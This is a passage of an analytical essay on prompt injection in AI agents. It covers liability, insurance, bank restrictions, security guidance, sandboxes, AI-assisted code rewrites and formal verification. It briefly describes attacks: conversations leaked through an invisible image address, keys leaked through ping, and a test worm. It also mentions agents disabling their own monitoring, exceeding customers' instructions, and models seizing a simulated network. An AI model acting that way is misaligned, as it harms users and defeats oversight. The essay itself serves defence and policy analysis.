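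A better argument is that the agent wasn't defective. The legal standard is the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and no one can reasonably expect a model to resist every possible text. The European Parliament and Council limited this argument by providing that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But they also state that a better product, even a later version from the same company, doesn't by itself show that the earlier one was defective. A court would have to decide how much resistance is enough, and the test results support almost any answer, because the best models resist nearly all human-written attacks but sometimes fail against persistent automated ones.

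The protections around the model are easier to judge. American courts commonly test for negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Clara's agent has 100,000 users and that each year 100 of them lose €8,000 each, or €800,000 in total. A rule that blocks payments to unknown recipients would prevent 90 percent of this loss, or €720,000, and cost the developer €200,000 a year. Leaving it out would then be negligent unless the inconvenience to users outweighs the remaining €520,000 a year, or €5.20 per user. A court could form a view on that, but it would have far more trouble deciding whether another month of training would have stopped the attack.

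Fault-based liability is therefore likely to encourage developers to use sandboxes, limits on tools and safe default settings, but it gives them little reason to invent better defences. The tugboat owner in the 1932 case was liable for not carrying a radio that already existed, and a developer who leaves an existing sandbox switched off is in a similar position.

### Insurers worry about losses that arrive together

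Insurers have reacted to AI partly by excluding it from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. Because such clauses are optional, their existence doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

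Their caution makes sense because many agents share the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance each year of losing $100,000. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $13 million, so the insurer can plan for it. If one prompt injection works on all the companies at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year.

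Some insurers sell dedicated cover instead. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. These policies might not cover an agent that was open to hijacking from its first day. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with a security standard and independent tests that include attacks on the model. This is closer to what rewarding safer products would require, but such cover is too new to have a record of claims.

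Insurers have imposed security conditions before. After a wave of ransomware around 2020, many required customers to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used this protection, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Multi-factor authentication was a known remedy, and insurers could ask about it on a form. They could also ask whether an agent runs in a sandbox or can pay strangers. Asking how well its model resists prompt injection would be less useful, because the answer changes with each new attack.

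### Do buyers insist on safe settings?

Large buyers have bargaining power that consumers lack. In April 2025, JPMorgan's head of security, Patrick Opet, published an open letter urging the bank's software suppliers to put security ahead of new features and ship products that are secure by default. The letter did not bind suppliers, though, and there is little public evidence that companies routinely require this in their contracts for agents.

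The US government, another powerful buyer, has become less demanding. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped its rule that all federal agencies must collect a standard security statement from software suppliers. Each agency now decides what to ask for. The statements covered how companies develop software, so they would have revealed little about prompt injection anyway.

In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved channels. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that other large American banks have introduced restrictions too. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing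 Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions reports that some agents had exceeded customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify them.

### Safer agents or fewer powers?

Supporters of liability can point out that many agents lack protections that already exist. OpenClaw's sandbox, for example, is off by default. A company that had to pay for the damage would have a strong reason to turn such a sandbox on. It could do so without a complete remedy for prompt injection, just as Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall without having flawless code. However, the European laws largely exempt free projects like OpenClaw, so they would affect it mainly through companies that resell it.

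Sceptics expect companies to respond by removing powers from agents, because they can't make the model reliable. JPMorgan's ban is an example, though the bank was also protecting its own systems. Blanket bans would keep out careful agents along with careless ones, but there are milder options. Hong describes how the German company Scalable Capital lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude place trades that the user has approved, but not withdraw money. Meta and the company Sierra are developing a standard that would let a business recognise a customer's agent and check what the customer has allowed it to do.

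The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 why the kind of liability affects whether companies cut back on dangerous activities. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to cut back. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too. Suppose a feature that lets an agent act on any incoming email earns its maker €5 per user a year but causes €8 of harm even after every reasonable precaution. The maker keeps selling the feature under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it loses €3 per user and withdraws the feature unless users are willing to pay at least €3 more. If they are, the maker keeps selling it and compensates the victims.

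On this view, limiting what agents may do is a sensible result wherever the harm exceeds the benefit. But a court sees the person who lost money and not the thousands who saved time, so it may restrict useful features as well. Liability could also discourage openness. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own published findings about agents disabling their monitoring as evidence against the company. Other companies may decide it is safer not to publish such findings. Compulsory reporting, as in the Cyber Resilience Act, reduces this problem because failing to report is also an offence.

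For now, liability seems more likely to make companies restrict agents' permissions than build models that resist injection. Restricting permissions would still be progress, as it was for Windows. But liability puts the least pressure on makers where hijackers have the most to gain. In Clara's case, European product liability would require the makers to pay €1,500 for the photos and nothing for the stolen €8,000. Banks may therefore have the strongest incentive to stop agents from paying strangers, to the extent that the law makes them refund such payments.

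## What could make hardening faster this time?

The EU will require products to ship with secure defaults from December 2027. For at least another year, the safety of most agents will therefore depend on what their makers are able and willing to do. These makers have several tools that Microsoft lacked in 1995, and AI has greatly reduced the effort needed for some of the slowest work in software security, though it also helps attackers.

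### What agent makers inherit

In 1995, outsiders who found a flaw had little reason to report it to the vendor. Netscape began paying people who reported flaws in its browser that October, but the practice spread slowly, and Microsoft started its first regular bug bounties only in 2013. Microsoft opened its online update service for Windows in 1998, and the CVE catalogue of known flaws dates from 1999.

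Agent makers had all of this from the start, though some of it suits them less well. When OpenAI launched a bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded tricks that make a model break its rules, because these weren't separate bugs that a programmer could fix directly. Bounties work best for errors in the scaffolding, the software around the model.

Automatic delivery saves the most time. Most server owners never installed the patch that would have stopped Slammer, whereas OpenAI could deliver its retrained Atlas model to every user. But the time from a public warning to a safe default has not shrunk as clearly:

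| | Buffer overflows in Windows | Prompt injection in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed public explanation | 1996 | 2023 |
| Protection built in but off | 2001 (Windows XP firewall) | By April 2026 (sandbox) |
| Protection on by default | August 2004 | Not by April 2026 |
| Time from explanation to safe default | Almost 8 years | More than 3 years so far |

The comparison is fair in that neither protection removes the underlying flaw, though it is slightly generous to Windows, because the Morris worm had already used a buffer overflow in 1988. OpenClaw's developers also had an easier task than Microsoft, because they were releasing a new product in 2025 and had no existing users to upset. They could have turned the sandbox on from the first day. Faster delivery helps only if developers decide to ship the safer setting.

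### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Agent makers already have plenty of security advice. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a list of ten risks for agent applications in December 2025, weeks after OpenClaw came out. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency issued guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the British agency summarised the advice it had written with its four allies. The advice warns of agents with overly broad access and of actions that happen faster than people can review them.

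The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The brief describes what some developers already do to secure the model, the restrictions around it, the scaffolding and the tools. For example, some agents won't automatically open a web address that isn't already in a public index. That should block the trick used against ChatGPT's Mac app, which put a user's conversations into the address of an invisible image. It wouldn't necessarily stop the attack on Claude Code that leaked keys through `ping`, since that command doesn't open a web page. Other developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent can act but has no access to the user's accounts, or a directory of tools they have checked.

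The forum's main advice agrees with the research on system-level defences. The forum warns that "robust agent security should not rely on detection alone" and recommends limits that no text can override. But it overstates what CaMeL can do when it claims that the system "always knows exactly where each piece of data originated". Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL can lose track of where data came from when one agent passes text to another.

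None of these documents is binding. So far, NIST has mostly produced a request for information and a summary of the replies. The closest AI counterpart to Microsoft's SDL is NIST's 2024 supplement to its general advice on secure development. It covers building and testing models but not running them, which is when an agent reads email from strangers. The SDL was binding because a product couldn't ship without the central group's review, and voluntary advice from outside can't impose that requirement on a company. Of the compulsory rules, only the EU's duty to report attacks already applies.

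There is little evidence of adoption. The Frontier Model Forum supports its examples largely with the companies' own statements, which show that a measure exists but not how many products use it. The best count is still the small survey of OpenClaw settings from April 2026, more than four months after OWASP published its list. None of the owners in the survey used the sandbox, so it gives no sign that published advice had reached them.

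### Changing a program's language in eleven days

Under Google's policy of changing only new code, it takes about 6 to 9 years for 90 percent of the old flaws to disappear, given the average flaw lifetimes used earlier. Google avoided rewriting everything because rewrites are notoriously slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why a nine-month estimate can turn into two years. While one team translates the old program, others keep adding features to it that the translators then have to add too.

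Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, avoided this problem by switching languages quickly. Its developers had written it mainly in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. They tested every change with a tool that detects memory errors and ran fuzzing around the clock, but use-after-free bugs kept appearing. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought the project in 2025.

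Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version. Two others were shown only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and told to find faults. Another copy applied the corrections. At peak, about 64 copies worked in parallel. Bun's tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged it once they all passed.

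The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. By July it was widely used. Willison (2026) found traces of it in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on millions of devices.

One of the 19 errors shows how Rust helps. Claude had copied an old mistake that could make Bun write just past the end of a list, and an error in the translation triggered it in real projects. The old Mac and Linux versions, which Bun's developers had compiled without bounds checks, would have written outside the list, but the Rust version stopped.

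Bun is only partly memory-safe. About 4 percent of its Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and it still relies on large C and C++ components, including the engine that runs JavaScript. The 128 fixes don't measure security, since they range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. The method also depends on thorough tests that work whatever language the program is written in. A company with a 20-year-old program and few tests would have to write those tests first, although AI could help with that too.

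### From testing some inputs to proving all of them

Even a very thorough fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Since the rewrite, Bun's fuzzer has done 100 billion runs of the code that reads files and scripts. There are about 1.1 trillion (256⁵) possible five-byte inputs, so even if every run had tried a different one, the fuzzer would have covered less than a tenth.

Formal verification replaces testing on sample inputs with a mathematical proof that no input can make a program do something forbidden. Someone states exactly what the program must never do, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. This used to take far too much work for ordinary software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. CompCert, a verified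 compiler for C, took about three person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. While writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so they already had small test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes.

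The guarantee doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call. It also applies only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, which have a simpler instruction set than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. A compiler produces different machine code for each type, so the proofs don't automatically carry over to x86. That gap may close soon. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers the complete run of an x86 program on Linux. A team produced the proof with AI models and expert guidance.

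A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean language's supporting code, which the program runs on. Proofs about compiled machine code reduce this risk because they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they still rely on a description of the processor and operating system.

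Other mistakes come from proving the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to stating what a program should do. Their company sells verification, so it has an interest in this view, but their example is fair. The head of Claude Code asked a model to formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and got 16 fixes from a few short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them did not show that the rest of the toolkit was correct.

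The example also shows that AI can now harden agent scaffolding as well as older software. AI could also strengthen system-level defences. Garby and colleagues already have computer-checked proofs for their small agent language, and similar proofs for a sandbox could rule out some ways of escaping it.

Neither method addresses the model-level vulnerability. In the `ping` attack, the code around the model worked correctly. A proof could guarantee that an agent never runs `ping` without permission, because that rule is precise, but nobody has a precise rule for identifying which instructions a user would want the model to follow.

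### Agents also write the flaws

AI also speeds up the writing of new code, much of which is insecure. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of proposed code changes on GitHub that agents first drafted rose from 17 to more than 40 percent between March and September 2026. In popular projects, 58 percent of the changes that agents submitted received no explicit review.

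Researchers tested whether coding agents learn from their mistakes. They picked 14 Python tasks on which Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code had all written working but vulnerable code, and showed each agent the failed security tests. The agents repaired the code 86 percent of the time. In a new session, on a task that invited the same type of flaw, they produced it again in 26.7 percent of attempts, compared with 27.5 percent for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

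Published advice hardly helped. With all 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles in the prompt, the rate was 24.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 16.7 percent when the researchers restated the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand. It fell to 11.5 percent with a system they built to rewrite such principles after each failure and keep only the versions that work in new tests.

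These rates are higher than they would be in everyday work, because Guo and colleagues chose tasks that the agents often failed. All three agents also ran on the same model, Qwen3.6, so stronger models may do better. But the result is still a reason for caution about relying on general guidance. It also suggests that companies should give their coding agents tested rules, which they can do for every task, whereas human developers have to remember their security training.

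AI will leave ordinary software safer overall only if people remove flaws faster than agents and programmers add them. If agents double the amount of new code without making it safer, people have to find flaws twice as fast, in an average of 15 months instead of 30, to keep the total number of flaws steady.

### Attackers get the same speed-up

People are finding flaws faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Officials at the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. According to The Record, the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had been hidden for years.

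Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security professionals had built to test defences. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attacks can still increase without new weaknesses, because attackers can do a lot of damage with old flaws that organisations never fixed, and AI lets them try more targets for less money.

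Attackers may not depend on old flaws for long. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although it had not planted any flaw for them to find. The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company might have stopped them. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that such progress changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. When WannaCry struck, many organisations had not installed a patch released 59 days earlier.

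Ross Anderson's imaginary system helps to show who gains when both sides speed up. In a year, the attacker finds about one of its million bugs and the defender about one percent of them. Suppose AI makes every hour of both sides' work *s* times as productive. After a year, the attacker has found about *s* bugs, and the defender has missed each of them with probability e^(−s/100):

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Of these, bugs the defender has missed |
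|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 |

At first the attacker gains, because the defender still misses most bugs. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them and the attacker has nothing left to use. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the defender adds no new bugs and that every fix reaches every user immediately. Still, it suggests the same technology can make software more dangerous for a few years and safer afterwards. For the kinds of flaw it covers, a proof gives the defender the result in the last row without a search for individual bugs.

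Prompt injection doesn't follow this pattern, because defenders can't work through every wording of an attack as they could a program's finite number of bugs. Training against automated attackers such as GPT-Red makes successful wordings rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

### Which delays can shrink?

| Step | Evidence that it can be faster | What could still hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a fix | One retrained model can reach all Atlas users | Agents and models on people's own computers |
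| Turning on a protection | OpenClaw's sandbox already exists and stopped the test worm | Makers who fear losing useful features |
| Replacing memory-unsafe code | Claude translated Bun in 11 days | Programs without thorough tests |
| Ruling out crashes and memory errors | Claude's proofs cover 123 libraries | Functions, processors and assumptions outside the proofs |

Getting safer software to users may become harder. OpenClaw reached 40,000 active installations within about five months, and the project doesn't control its users' computers. If it changes a default, existing users may keep their old settings, as administrators did when they upgraded to Windows Server 2003. People who have downloaded a model can also keep using it long after its maker has trained a more resistant one.

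Other steps depend on research. The Frontier Model Forum lists several open problems, including permissions that an agent receives for one task and loses when the task ends. These would limit what a hijacker can do, but they fit badly with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Existing login systems are also a problem because their designers assumed a predictable program acting for one known user. The forum also notes that many agent security problems have no standard tests. Without them, buyers can't compare products and courts can't easily decide how much resistance to attack is enough.

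The hardest problem is still building a model that reliably keeps instructions apart from data. AI might speed up research on this, as it has sped up rewriting code and writing proofs. But in those cases a computer could check the result, by running Bun's million checks or verifying each step of a proof. There is no such check for whether an agent has followed only the instructions its user would have approved.
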